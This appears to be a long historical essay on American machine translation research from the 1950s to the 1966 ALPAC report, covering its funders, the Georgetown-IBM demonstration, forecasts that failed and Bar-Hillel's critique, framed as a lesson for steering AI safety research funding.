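# Machine translation's funding booms and busts, and what they teach about steering AI research

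## Who paid for machine translation research, and what did they want from it?

Machine translation (MT) is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. American research on it began around 1950, soon after the first electronic computers were built, and for the next fifteen years most of the money came from the armed services, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic science. Most of these funders wanted Russian scientific writing translated into readable English. Funding grew on the strength of large promises, declined around the time of a critical official report in 1966, and returned in the 1980s and 1990s under a new system in which competing teams took the same scored tests.

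Georges Artsrouni in France and Petr Troyanskii in Russia both patented mechanical dictionaries for translation in 1933, before there were computers. But Hutchins (1997), in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation*, notes that many machine translation pioneers had not heard of either man until the late 1950s.

### How the first systems worked

*The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005) describes the earliest systems as large bilingual dictionaries, with one or more equivalents for each entry, plus some rules for putting the output in the right order. Even looking up a word was difficult, because a Russian noun has about a dozen forms and a verb has many more. By 1948 two British researchers, Andrew Booth and Richard Richens, had a method in which the machine searched for the whole word and, if that failed, dropped letters from the end one at a time until it found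 a match. It then looked up the dropped letters in a separate list of endings. Given "running", it would find "run" and then work out what the ending did. The alternative was to store every form of every word separately, which made the search simple but the dictionary enormous.

Words with several meanings were a worse problem. Many systems printed all the candidate translations side by side and left the choice to the reader. *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966) reprints four systems' translations of one Russian article on space biology. In the Bunker-Ramo Corporation's version, scientists send up the seeds of "onion/bow" and hope for cooperation among the countries of "the world/peace", because in each case one Russian word has both meanings. The Air Force's system more often picked a single meaning, which reads better but gives the reader no warning when the choice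 is wrong. It translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

Some groups tried to do better with hand-written grammar rules. Ida Rhodes, at the National Bureau of Standards, devised a method called predictive analysis. The machine reads a word, works out from its ending what part it could play in the sentence, and predicts what else must appear. Anything that doesn't fit goes into a "hindsight pool" for later. If a compulsory prediction, such as a subject for the verb, is still unmet at the end of the sentence, the translation is probably faulty. The method analyzed grammar but not meaning. Edward Cannon of the Bureau told Congress in 1960 that his group would have to print several versions of a word until someone solved the problem of meaning, and that he was not certain anyone could.

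The agencies paying for machine translation disagreed about whether postediting, in which a person corrects the machine's translation before anyone uses it, was a failure or a normal step. In *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' report on four days of hearings, the Army's witness reserved the name "machine translation" for output that was 90 to 95 percent accurate, counted by whole sentences, without editing. Leon Dostert, who ran the MT project at Georgetown University, answered that every staff of human translators he had known employed revisers too. Robert Samson, of the Air Force, thought that readers could do the editing in their heads and that smoothing the English was a luxury. Much of this disagreement comes down to what the translation is for, since someone skimming a hundred Soviet papers to find the one worth keeping can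 put up with very bad English.

### How the idea reached the funders

Warren Weaver brought MT to the attention of funders. He was a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a private philanthropy. In March 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to ask whether a computer might translate. He described translation as a problem for UNESCO and for "the constructive and peaceful future of the planet", and his stated motive had nothing to do with intelligence work (Weaver and Wiener, 1947). He would have settled for translations of scientific texts only, in inelegant but intelligible English. Wiener thought the idea premature because the boundaries between words in different languages were too vague. Weaver replied that a vocabulary of 2,000 words, with every possible two-word combination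 added as if it were a word, came to only four million entries.

Money was part of the conversation almost from the start. Two days after his first letter Weaver met Booth, who was looking for support for a computer in London, and suggested translation as a use for it. Non-numerical uses of this kind, as Hutchins explains, were more likely to attract American funding. (The House committee dated this exchange to 1946, as many later writers have; Hutchins blames Booth's own published account and finds no document to support it.)

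In July 1949 Weaver sent some thirty acquaintances a memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), which begins with a story from the war. A mathematician wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish, simplified the spelling, and enciphered it as columns of five-digit numbers. A colleague who did not know Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish, recovered the text by the next day. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters, and concluded that languages must share some statistical properties. He therefore found it "very tempting" to treat a Chinese book as an English book written in a Chinese code, which code-breaking might undo.

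The analogy fails because the colleague deciphered the message without translating it. He recovered Turkish text that he could not read, and he even thought he had failed. John Hutchins made the general point in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (MT News International, 1999) that Weaver had confused deciphering with translating, which is easy to do when the same person does both, and that MT researchers soon saw the mistake.

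One of the better ideas in Weaver's memorandum was to use context to resolve ambiguous words. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees only that word cannot tell which, but the meaning becomes clear if the reader also sees enough words on either side. Weaver wanted someone to measure how many words were needed, and he expected the number to be small in technical writing and perhaps zero in mathematics. He also appealed to a theorem in logic and speculated that all languages share an underlying structure, through which a translator could go from one language to another. He called perfect translation almost surely unattainable and aimed instead for a known percentage of error at a stated level of confidence.

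MT News International attributes much of the memorandum's effect to Weaver's influence with senior policy-makers in US government agencies. Research soon started at the University of Washington, the University of California at Los Angeles and MIT, which in 1951 gave the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the first full-time paid post in the field. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the first conference, in June 1952, and the CIA sent people to it. Government money followed a public demonstration by Georgetown and the computer company IBM in January 1954.

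### Why Russian science?

Most of the agencies paid for research because they wanted to use the results in their own work. They shared a worry about Soviet science. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) cites a 1948 study which found that a third of all scientific papers in languages other than English were in Russian. Few American scientists could read them, and in 1947 only 17 American high schools taught the language. Scientists also believed that technical Russian was much easier than literary Russian, with fewer verb tenses and a limited vocabulary, so it looked like a sensible place to begin. Gordin, in *The dostoevsky machine in Georgetown*, calls machine translation in part a response to a "perceived crisis". "Perceived" is a fair word, because much of the evidence came from people who wanted the machines built.

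The CIA was the first agency to take an interest in machine translation, in 1951. Borel (1960), a CIA assistant director, told Congress in his statement *Machine Translation* that the agency had always wanted a "usable product" soon, even if it was far from perfect. Human translators were then putting about 53 million words of Russian scientific literature into English each year, out of some 780 million that the CIA thought were available. Borel gave seven reasons for wanting a machine, including speed, volume and uniform quality. He also argued that more translations would create more demand for them, and that a machine translating out of English could produce cheap American publications for poor countries, where cheap Soviet-bloc ones had almost no competition.

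The CIA did not want to run the programme, so in 1955 it approached the NSF, which agreed in 1956 to administer the research. Defense Department officials also took part in these talks. They declined to fund Dostert's proposal but said they would be very interested once someone had shown that it worked.

By 1960 the Air Force, Navy and Army each had a machine translation programme. The Air Force complained that the volume of foreign literature delayed use of the material by five to eight months, and it wanted translations for its intelligence staff, map-makers and research laboratories. The Navy hoped to spare its analysts from translating documents themselves and to avoid paying for engineering that had already been done abroad. The Army also cited intelligence, along with its long interest in computers.

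The estimates of need are somewhat suspect. One survey put the intelligence agencies' requirement at 170 million Russian words in 1960, against 26 million translated, but the Planning Research Corporation made it for IBM, which was building a machine to fill the gap. The advisory committee that reported in 1966 could not find any intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translators.

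The NSF had both practical and scientific reasons to fund this research. A 1958 law told it to develop better ways of making scientific information available, including mechanised systems, but it also funded language research on its scientific merits. It told Congress that it gave its grantees no instructions, but it could still influence them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed to work on Russian nuclear physics, but changed to biochemistry after discussions with the CIA and the NSF because another group was already covering nuclear physics.

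Most American groups worked on translating Russian into English. There were exceptions. The Army paid the University of Texas $100,000 a year to study German and English in both directions, IBM worked on French at its own expense, and King and Chang's *Machine Translation of Chinese* (1963) reported good progress. Translation out of English got little further than preliminary studies, such as Georgetown's on Chinese and Arabic. Hardly any of the research was aimed at commercial users. According to Hutchins, demand from international trade, and from governments and communities with several official languages, dates from the mid-1970s. The field therefore had very few customers, nearly all of them federal agencies, and nobody else to sell to if those agencies lost interest.

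### How much they spent

The best funding totals come from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The National Academy of Sciences set up the committee in 1964 to advise the agencies, and it wrote the critical report of November 1966.

| Sponsor | Years covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1956–1965 | $9,613,000 |
| Army | 1958–1965 | $1,322,000 |
| Navy | 1953–1965 | $971,600 |
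| *Defense Department, all three services* | | *$11,906,600* |
| National Science Foundation | 1954–1965 | $6,585,227 |
| CIA | 1958–1963 | $1,314,869 |
| **All agencies** | | **$19,806,696** |

The Defense Department supplied 60 percent of the money, and the Air Force alone nearly half. The CIA's figure is too low, because the National Academy of Sciences report lists another $305,000 that the agency passed to Georgetown through the NSF between 1956 and 1958, and neither agency's total includes it. The grand total is also an estimate, since each agency decided for itself what counted as MT research. A good part of the translation budget paid for the study of language. The NSF counted especially broadly. Its largest grantee, the University of Pennsylvania, received almost $1.4 million, and at least the university's early grants were for analysing English sentences so that computers could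 retrieve information.

### The Air Force gets its machine

The Air Force's translating machine is the clearest case of a sponsor buying something for its own use. In 1953 and 1954 the Navy paid the International Telemeter Corporation to develop a high-capacity photographic memory, and in May 1956 the Air Force hired the memory's inventor, Gilbert King, to build the machine around it. King later moved to IBM, which took over the work. Erwin Reifler's group at the University of Washington compiled the machine's Russian dictionary.

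The first version, Mark I, kept its dictionary on a ten-inch glass disc. *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I* (Shiner, 1958) describes 700 circular tracks holding 30 million bits as tiny black and clear marks. Typists who knew the Cyrillic alphabet, but not necessarily Russian, copied the text onto punched paper tape. The machine treated each Russian word as a binary number, and the disc held the entries in numerical order, so a beam of light could step across the tracks until it passed the word's place in the order, then read one track in full. The machine took the longest match it could find, so it chose "time constant" over "time". An electric typewriter printed the English, with slashes between alternatives, and switched to red ink for any word not in the dictionary.

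*The Photoscopic Language Translator* (Macdonald, 1960) reports that the machine had been translating the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* into rough English for a year. Its dictionary had about 55,000 stems, or half a million words with their endings. It could handle 30 words a second, but typing at the input and output kept it well below that speed. IBM was already building a transistorised successor, Mark II, which was supposed to meet all the government's known translation needs on its own.

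In December 1962 a committee of Air Force scientific advisers recommended using Mark II to translate at least 100,000 Russian words a day. The machine, officially the AN/GSQ-16, went into full operation in February 1964 at the Foreign Technology Division, the Air Force's centre for studying foreign weapons and science, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. IBM (1964) called its operation of the system successful, and the machine did reach the recommended volume, averaging 103,146 words per working day that summer while running for about 13 hours a day.

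Shiner had expected lookup on the optical disc to cost about 50 cents per thousand words. The consultants Arthur D. Little put the cost of the whole process at the Foreign Technology Division at $36 per thousand Russian words, leaving out overhead and equipment. Lookup was cheap, but postediting took 31 percent of the money, and putting the page back together, with its equations and figures, took 40 percent. The division's own human translators cost about $40 per thousand words, and outside contractors cost $33.

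The Air Force's machine translation system took an average of 109 days to return a document. Contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, so on those averages they were faster for documents under about 34,000 words. The Air Force had received the machine it asked for, but then found that translation itself had never been the main expense or the main delay.

### Steering, busts and AI safety

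Steering here means deliberately changing which questions a research field works on, through money, tests, rules or jobs. The sponsors of machine translation (MT) did it with contracts, and in the Berkeley case a few conversations were enough. A funding bust is a fall in research money fast enough to end projects and drive trained people out of a field, as happened to American MT after 1966. Safety-relevant AI research is work meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable, controllable or hard to misuse, including tests for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who wants more of it has to steer a field much larger and richer than MT ever was. The question is how far the history of MT can guide them, particularly on how funders and governments can change what AI researchers study without causing another bust.

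## What was promised, and what could the systems do?

Most of the government's money for MT came after 7 January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM showed officials and reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. Earlier researchers had worked on paper or with punched cards, and the public had never seen a translation program running on a computer. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first MT conference in 1952 as a sceptic and came away wanting a small practical experiment instead of more theory. Thomas Watson of IBM, an old friend of Dostert's, agreed to collaborate, and IBM supplied a 701 computer and a mathematician, Peter Sheridan, to program it. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown,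 worked out the rules.

### What the machine did

Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed the program from its makers' accounts. It had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, with word stems and endings counted separately. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. The first code determined which rule the machine applied. Following that rule, the machine checked the codes on a neighbouring item, then picked an equivalent or reversed the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". In *ugla*, the code on the ending selected the second meaning, so the machine printed "angle".

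The codes fitted the chosen sentences closely. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and often just means "is". The machine printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" because the entry for the name Vladimir carried the code for "appears". A sentence saying that Vladimir was somebody's boss would have been mistranslated. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the code for "constitutes" was attached to "compounds", the word next to the verb, although the subject is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

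Dostert and Garvin took most of their sentences from organic chemistry and added about a dozen on politics, law and other general subjects. They put only the words that those sentences needed into the dictionary. IBM announced "more than sixty" sentences, and Hutchins can account for 61. Many follow one pattern, in which someone prepares or obtains one substance from another. None of the Russian sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so Garvin tied the few that appeared in the English to particular words.

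Members of the Georgetown group always denied that the demonstration was a fraud, and the program really did run. Hutchins accepts their defence for the chemistry sentences, since the program could have handled others with the same structure if it had more dictionary entries. He rejects it for the general sentences, which reporters liked best, because they depended on entries written specially for the demonstration.

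### The forecasts, checked

Reporters copied much of their material from IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). In it Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might well be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. He also warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Most newspapers printed both the forecast and the warning, but people remembered the forecast.

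Other predictions came from interviews. Ubell's *It's all done by machine* (1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, quoted Dostert and reported that the computer had broken down twice during the demonstration. Cuthbert Hurd, who ran IBM's side, spoke to the New York Times, and Hutchins (1994) reprints its report in full in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*. A month later, Sheridan made a forecast in the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), and the Financial Times (1954) printed another without naming its source.

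| Forecast | Who made it | Where it appeared | The position by the mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of meaning in important fields of several languages, in three to five years | Dostert | IBM | Georgetown's 1962 output needed postediting |
| About 100 rules for scientific writing, or for 20,000 words | Dostert | IBM; Ubell | Georgetown had abandoned the 1954 rules |
| Machines that read printed Russian, in three to five years | Dostert | Ubell | The Air Force still used typists |
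| A computer designed for translation, in three to five years | Hurd | New York Times, in Hutchins | The Air Force had one by about 1959 |
| A machine that translates a whole Russian book, in three to five years | Sheridan | Globe and Mail | Large volumes, but only with postediting |
| A multilingual translator for business and science by 1958 | Unnamed | Financial Times | Nothing of the kind |

The hardware forecast came true roughly on time, but the forecasts about language all failed. ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee, reported that when the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, the postedited result took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

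IBM's release includes Dostert's figure of a hundred rules, as an estimate for scientific and technical literature in general. Hutchins mistakenly thinks that the release omitted the figure and that Dostert must have given it to journalists on the day. The figure of 20,000 words appears in Ubell's article. Neither version of the estimate was based on a count, since nobody had yet tried the method on a larger vocabulary.

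Ubell also wrote that the machine would eventually choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron" in a passage about a woman who taxis her plane on the apron and then goes home to do housework. No other newspaper reported this, and Hutchins suspects that Ubell made it up, though it is a good example of the problem of ambiguous words.

### The money that followed

The CIA paid Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the NSF, and later nearly $1.5 million. Dostert was a good friend of Allen Dulles, who ran the agency. The Georgetown group grew to more than twenty researchers, the largest MT team in the country. They studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them, and Dostert set four groups to work on rival methods.

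Growth elsewhere was just as fast. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who had held the field's first full-time post, visited almost all the main American centres in late 1958 for a survey sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the world spent not much more than $10,000 on MT research in 1952 and had about three people working on it full-time. For 1958 he estimated $3 million and 200 to 250 people, with half the money spent in the United States. Soviet research had started too. Dmitri Panov, who led one of the main Soviet groups, apparently saw a demonstration at IBM early in 1954, and his survey of the prospects later that year won support from the KGB.

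The demonstration can't explain all of this. Duncan Harkin, a Defense Department official, already expected at the 1952 conference that American agencies would pay for MT projects. In 1955, Defense Department officials turned Dostert down until somebody could show that his proposal worked, so they had evidently not accepted the January 1954 demonstration as proof.

### Why a small vocabulary hides the difficulty

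Garvin could choose which meanings to include in his 250-entry dictionary. He gave the common Russian preposition *na* two English equivalents, "on" and "for", and he needed "for" to translate a sentence about Vladimir going to work. Bunker-Ramo's system, which had to handle general scientific text, repeatedly printed "on/in/at/to" for the same preposition in 1964. Its output was much harder to read than Garvin's, even though its dictionary was better.

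The 1954 method also got harder to extend as the dictionary grew, because each word's codes had to work with every word that might appear next to it. Two hundred and fifty entries can form 62,500 ordered pairs, but Garvin's codes had to work only for the few that occurred in his sentences. The 20,000 words in Dostert's forecast can form 400 million pairs.

Choices also multiply within a sentence. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey, worked through a twenty-word Russian sentence that, on plausible assumptions, has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Even if a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, 81 possibilities remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and someone who picked blindly among them would be wrong eighty times out of eighty-one. Bar-Hillel thought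 that no existing method could get even this far without damaging the quality. He adopted the phrase "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a problem takes a fifth of the effort, when it takes many times more than everything before it.

ALPAC's 1966 report shows the two kinds of output on one page. The four systems' translations of the article on space biology appear above eleven sentences from 1954, such as "TNT is produced from coal" and "The price of crude oil is determined by the market", which need no correction. One of the four translations came from a European research centre at Ispra in Italy, which ran essentially Georgetown's own later system. It has "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs and algae growing in "feed environments". It also has the word "LUK", left in Russian letter for letter, evidently because the dictionary lacked it. Bunker-Ramo's system translated the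 same word as "onion/bow". Adding a missing word to the dictionary fills the gap in the translation but may introduce a choice that the machine can't make.

ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee judged real systems against the 1954 demonstration without acknowledging how artificial it was. This seems a little hard on ALPAC, which described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and noted elsewhere that good output on such text had no practical significance. Still, the comparison doesn't show that MT had got worse in ten years, because the text had changed from sentences the researchers picked to an article a Russian biologist wrote.

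Some later demonstrators went further than Dostert. In September 1961 a group under Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start a company, showed a conference at Teddington in England excellent translations from *Pravda* but refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins concludes that they had deceived their audience, without Georgetown's approval. The obvious safeguard is to have someone outside the group choose the test texts.

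### "The box was in the pen"

In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued against the goal of "fully automatic high quality translation", by which he meant output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help. In his example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the reader is told that the box was in the pen. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and any reader of English picks the second without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel asserted that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

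His reason was that the clue isn't in the text. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, so they can tell that the box is in a playpen. Weaver's memorandum had relied on the surrounding words to work out the meaning of an ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who use what they already know. A computer could take in the whole book and still lack the fact that it needs. Noting which words tend to occur together wouldn't help either, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words and need different translations of "pen".

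Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that one could give the machine the knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and people know infinitely many things. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody in 1960 had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right time.

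Bar-Hillel's example was not enough to show that the goal was out of reach, because he also needed to show how often such sentences occur. He admitted that he had no idea, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He also defined high quality by the average human translator, who makes mistakes too, so a machine that misread "pen" but made fewer errors elsewhere could meet his standard. He was also inconsistent about how long the obstacle would last. In the appendix he mostly wrote of "the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he claimed that the goal was unattainable "altogether".

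His stronger claim was wrong. Today's large language models read the passage about Little John correctly and translate it into other languages. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because the models learn much of the knowledge it would have contained from enormous quantities of text, and they can combine facts in ways that no one listed beforehand. But Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge from outside the text, and right about the machines of his time. The magnetic drums on which the 701 kept its dictionary held about 41,000 characters, or a few dozen typed pages. That was far too little for an encyclopedia, and no method existed for learning one from text.

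### What he wanted instead

Bar-Hillel wanted funding to continue. He proposed a "machine-post-editor partnership" that could compete commercially with human translators, and he thought centres working this way had a serious chance of doing so within a few years. He wanted researchers to find out by experiment how best to divide the work. For instance, a typist could mark which full stops end a sentence, since a person can see this at a glance and a program couldn't work it out cheaply. The partnership would also need good dictionaries and a machine to read print. By his figures, typing the Russian cost up to half a cent a word, while a complete human translation cost one to three cents.

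He warned strongly against settling for smooth English that would be right about 95 percent of the time. A reader can see that "onion/bow" needs attention, but a fluent wrong sentence gives no sign of its error, and somebody might act on it. He preferred rough output that offered several renderings and was reliable wherever it offered only one. This advice has held up better than his impossibility claim, since modern systems are nearly always fluent, even when they are wrong.

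In an earlier version of the argument, Bar-Hillel (1959) urged his more ambitious colleagues to go on with basic research, but not to discourage people who wanted to build "any system, any system, that does save valuable man-power" by telling them that something incomparably better would arrive tomorrow. He believed that researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for "the real thing".

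His own modest forecast also did poorly, at least at first. The Air Force built roughly the partnership he described, and in the mid-1960s it cost more than sending the work to outside contractors.

### Yngve's semantic barrier

Victor Yngve, who led MT research at MIT, reached a similar conclusion from inside the field. In a 1964 paper that ALPAC quoted, he wrote that work on MT had "come up against a semantic barrier". He argued that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text, and said he meant the word literally. Grammar rules like those he and others had spent a decade writing could parse a sentence, but they couldn't determine which of its possible meanings made sense.

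Yngve drew a different conclusion from Bar-Hillel's. He told John Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, that MT at that time served no useful purpose without postediting and was probably uneconomical with it. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though he said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would get the basic knowledge they lacked. He expected cheaper computers to make it economical if it proved possible. He turned out to be right on each of these points. ALPAC agreed that the work should continue for the sake of science, but did not consider the prospect of better practical translation a reason to fund it.

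A forecast without a date, like Yngve's, is hard to sell to an agency that wants Russian documents in English next year.

### What promises do

Sociologists of science who study expectations treat a forecast as an act that has consequences whether or not it comes true. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, applied this approach to American research on artificial intelligence. He started from the linguistic point that a promise commits the speaker to a future course of action. A promise can bring in money before there is any product. It also coordinates people who have never met, since they begin preparing for the same future. This happened in MT in 1954, when several groups started work after the demonstration. William Locke and Yngve at MIT founded a journal that year because many researchers had learned of Dostert's project from the newspapers, and private contacts were clearly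 no longer enough.

Funders eventually expect researchers to deliver what they promised. Garvey's main example is a set of predictions that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented in 1957, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid them and their colleagues generously for a decade, then cut the funding when the machines did not appear. According to the AI researcher Hans Moravec, researchers delivered much less than they had promised but felt that they couldn't promise less in their next proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more".

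Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, points out that the first MT researchers had modest aims. They expected poor output and proposed using human editors and narrow subject areas. After the early demonstrations, most groups assumed they had to aim for fully automatic translation of human quality, and treated postediting as a temporary embarrassment. When ALPAC judged the field, Hutchins argues, MT had failed "by its own criteria". The sponsors share the blame. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who later sat on ALPAC, blamed the idea of perfect automatic translation on "overzealous propagandists", but also on the wishful thinking of the people who hoped to use it.

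The opposing view is that modest claims would have won no money, and without money there would have been no field. Garvey himself calls promises "absolutely essential" to the funding of AI. Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract funds, and it did. Other MT researchers disliked his methods because he had gone to the newspapers with an unfinished system and passed off prepared sentences as translations. But some of them benefited from the interest he aroused.

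Some evidence suggests that researchers could get funding without bold forecasts. The CIA had told Congress that it would accept a product far from perfect, so long as it came soon. Harkin expected government money in 1952, before there was anything to show. The Navy's research office paid for Bar-Hillel's attack on the field's main goal. None of this proves that Dostert would have got his $400,000 with a more cautious forecast, but a working program and a friend at the head of the CIA might well have been enough to start the project. His forecast of "five, perhaps three years" probably added little to its appeal, and it set a deadline that would disappoint the sponsors if missed.

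Five years after ALPAC, researchers were still promising good machine translation soon. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, by Lehmann and Stachowitz, went to the Air Force in 1971. In his introduction to it, Zbigniew Pankowicz, the Air Force's evaluator, wrote that the all-or-nothing pursuit of perfect translation had probably done as much damage as the early announcements of quick and easy solutions. A few pages later he passed on the study's argument for new funding, that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future".

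## What did the 1966 ALPAC report test, and was its reasoning sound?

The agencies that funded MT asked for the review. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF had formed a joint group to coordinate their spending on language research, and the group soon decided it needed outside advice. In October 1963, according to the National Academy of Sciences report, the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the Academy on behalf of all three to set up a committee. ALPAC first met in April 1964. The NSF, the CIA and the Air Force split its $59,000 cost.

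John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a communications specialist, chaired the committee. Its other members were John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology; Eric Hamp, a Chicago linguist who replaced Charles Hockett early in 1965; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on MT but, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, had since stopped, disillusioned with its progress. The committee therefore had first-hand knowledge of the field's problems, but none of its members still worked on MT.

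Between June 1964 and March 1965 the committee heard from translators, the head of a translation agency, consultants, and MT researchers from Bunker-Ramo, IBM, the Itek Corporation and the University of Texas. Its witness list includes nobody from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, although ALPAC criticised that division's system more than any other. Pierce submitted the report in August 1965 and the Academy published it in November 1966, so the published report describes the systems of 1964 and early 1965.

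### Science or payoff?

ALPAC began by identifying two good reasons for an agency to fund research. One was that the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. The other was practical: the work clearly promised to cut costs early, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. ALPAC thought the agencies had paid for most machine translation research for practical reasons, so it judged the research by the practical test.

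This was a fair reading of what the sponsors wanted, since the CIA had asked for a usable product and the Air Force had bought a machine. But choosing the practical test decided much of the outcome in advance. MT had to beat the human translators whom the agencies could already hire, and do so soon. Working, or getting better, was not enough. A project like Yngve's at MIT could not pass, because it aimed at basic knowledge that might make good translation possible at some unknown date.

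Hutchins overstates slightly when he writes that ALPAC rejected the scientific reason, because the committee recommended that the government support linguistics, including work with computers, as a science. It applied the scientific test to linguistics and the practical test to translation.

The size of the translation business also mattered under the practical test. ALPAC estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation and the whole country about $22 million. It was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. It noted that the $20 million already spent on MT and related subjects was more than the government spent on translation in a year.

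That comparison is weaker than it looks. Hutchins thinks the agencies spent only about $12–13 million on MT research in the United States, because the $20 million figure includes a good deal of computer equipment, some work abroad and ALPAC's own costs. More importantly, an agency pays for a piece of research once but pays for translation every year. If the research had halved the government's translation bill, it would have paid back the full $20 million in about three years, so the main question was whether it could produce savings on that scale.

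### Were there enough translators?

ALPAC found that the United States had plenty of translators, although much of the case for MT rested on the belief that it had too few. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent documents to specialists working part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Some translators would work for $6 per thousand words or less.

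ALPAC also checked an earlier complaint from 45 information centres, most of them in the government, which had told a House committee that a lack of translators had limited their work. ALPAC wrote to all of them to ask why. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly said that they had been short of translators, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. Only one, a research centre outside the government, could not find qualified people. ALPAC concluded that this was a problem for the agencies' budgets, and that offices supporting MT research should not try to solve it.

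ALPAC suspected that the government was translating too much. One Soviet journal translated with NSF support had a circulation of 200. In a 1962 study, referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles as if they were submissions. They would have accepted 31 percent of the articles in physiology and 23 percent in biophysics, but 76 percent in cancer research. The committee also thought that heavy users of Russian papers might do better to learn the language, since several studies had found that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

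ALPAC's evidence that there were enough translators is convincing, but its evidence that there was enough translation is weaker, because it counted only what agencies asked for at the prices of the day. Seven of the centres wanted more translation than their budgets allowed, and a cheaper method could have helped them get it. The government also ran a free translation programme abroad, paid for with foreign currency from the sale of surplus crops, and demand was five times what the programme could supply. ALPAC dismissed this on the grounds that people want endless amounts of almost anything free, but if that is true, the need for translation depends on its price.

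The committee's better argument was that intelligence analysts had no time to read more than they already received. Cheap translations would not help them much, and bad ones that took longer to read would make things worse. So the case against MT depended on how good the machines' output was and how long it took to read.

### Rating sentences one at a time

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so Carroll devised one. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) used six English versions of *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics. Three were human translations, one published and two produced quickly, apparently by dictation. The other three came from MT programs identified only as A, B and C. Carroll picked 144 sentences at random from four passages and shuffled them so that raters could not use the context. No rater saw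 the same sentence in two versions.

Eighteen of the raters were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian. Another eighteen could read Russian well, and several of them translated scientific Russian for a living. Each rater read a translated English sentence and scored its intelligibility from 1 to 9, timing the process with a stopwatch. To check accuracy, the Russian readers then read the original sentence, while the students read a careful new English translation by two Harvard specialists. Both groups scored how much this second text added to what they had understood from the first. If it added a lot, the translation being tested had lost or distorted the meaning.

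The students gave the published translation a mean intelligibility score of 8.30, and the two quick human translations 8.21 and 7.36. The three machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that "the general idea is intelligible only after considerable study". The raters who knew Russian gave all six slightly higher scores, but they also rated every human translation well above every machine one.

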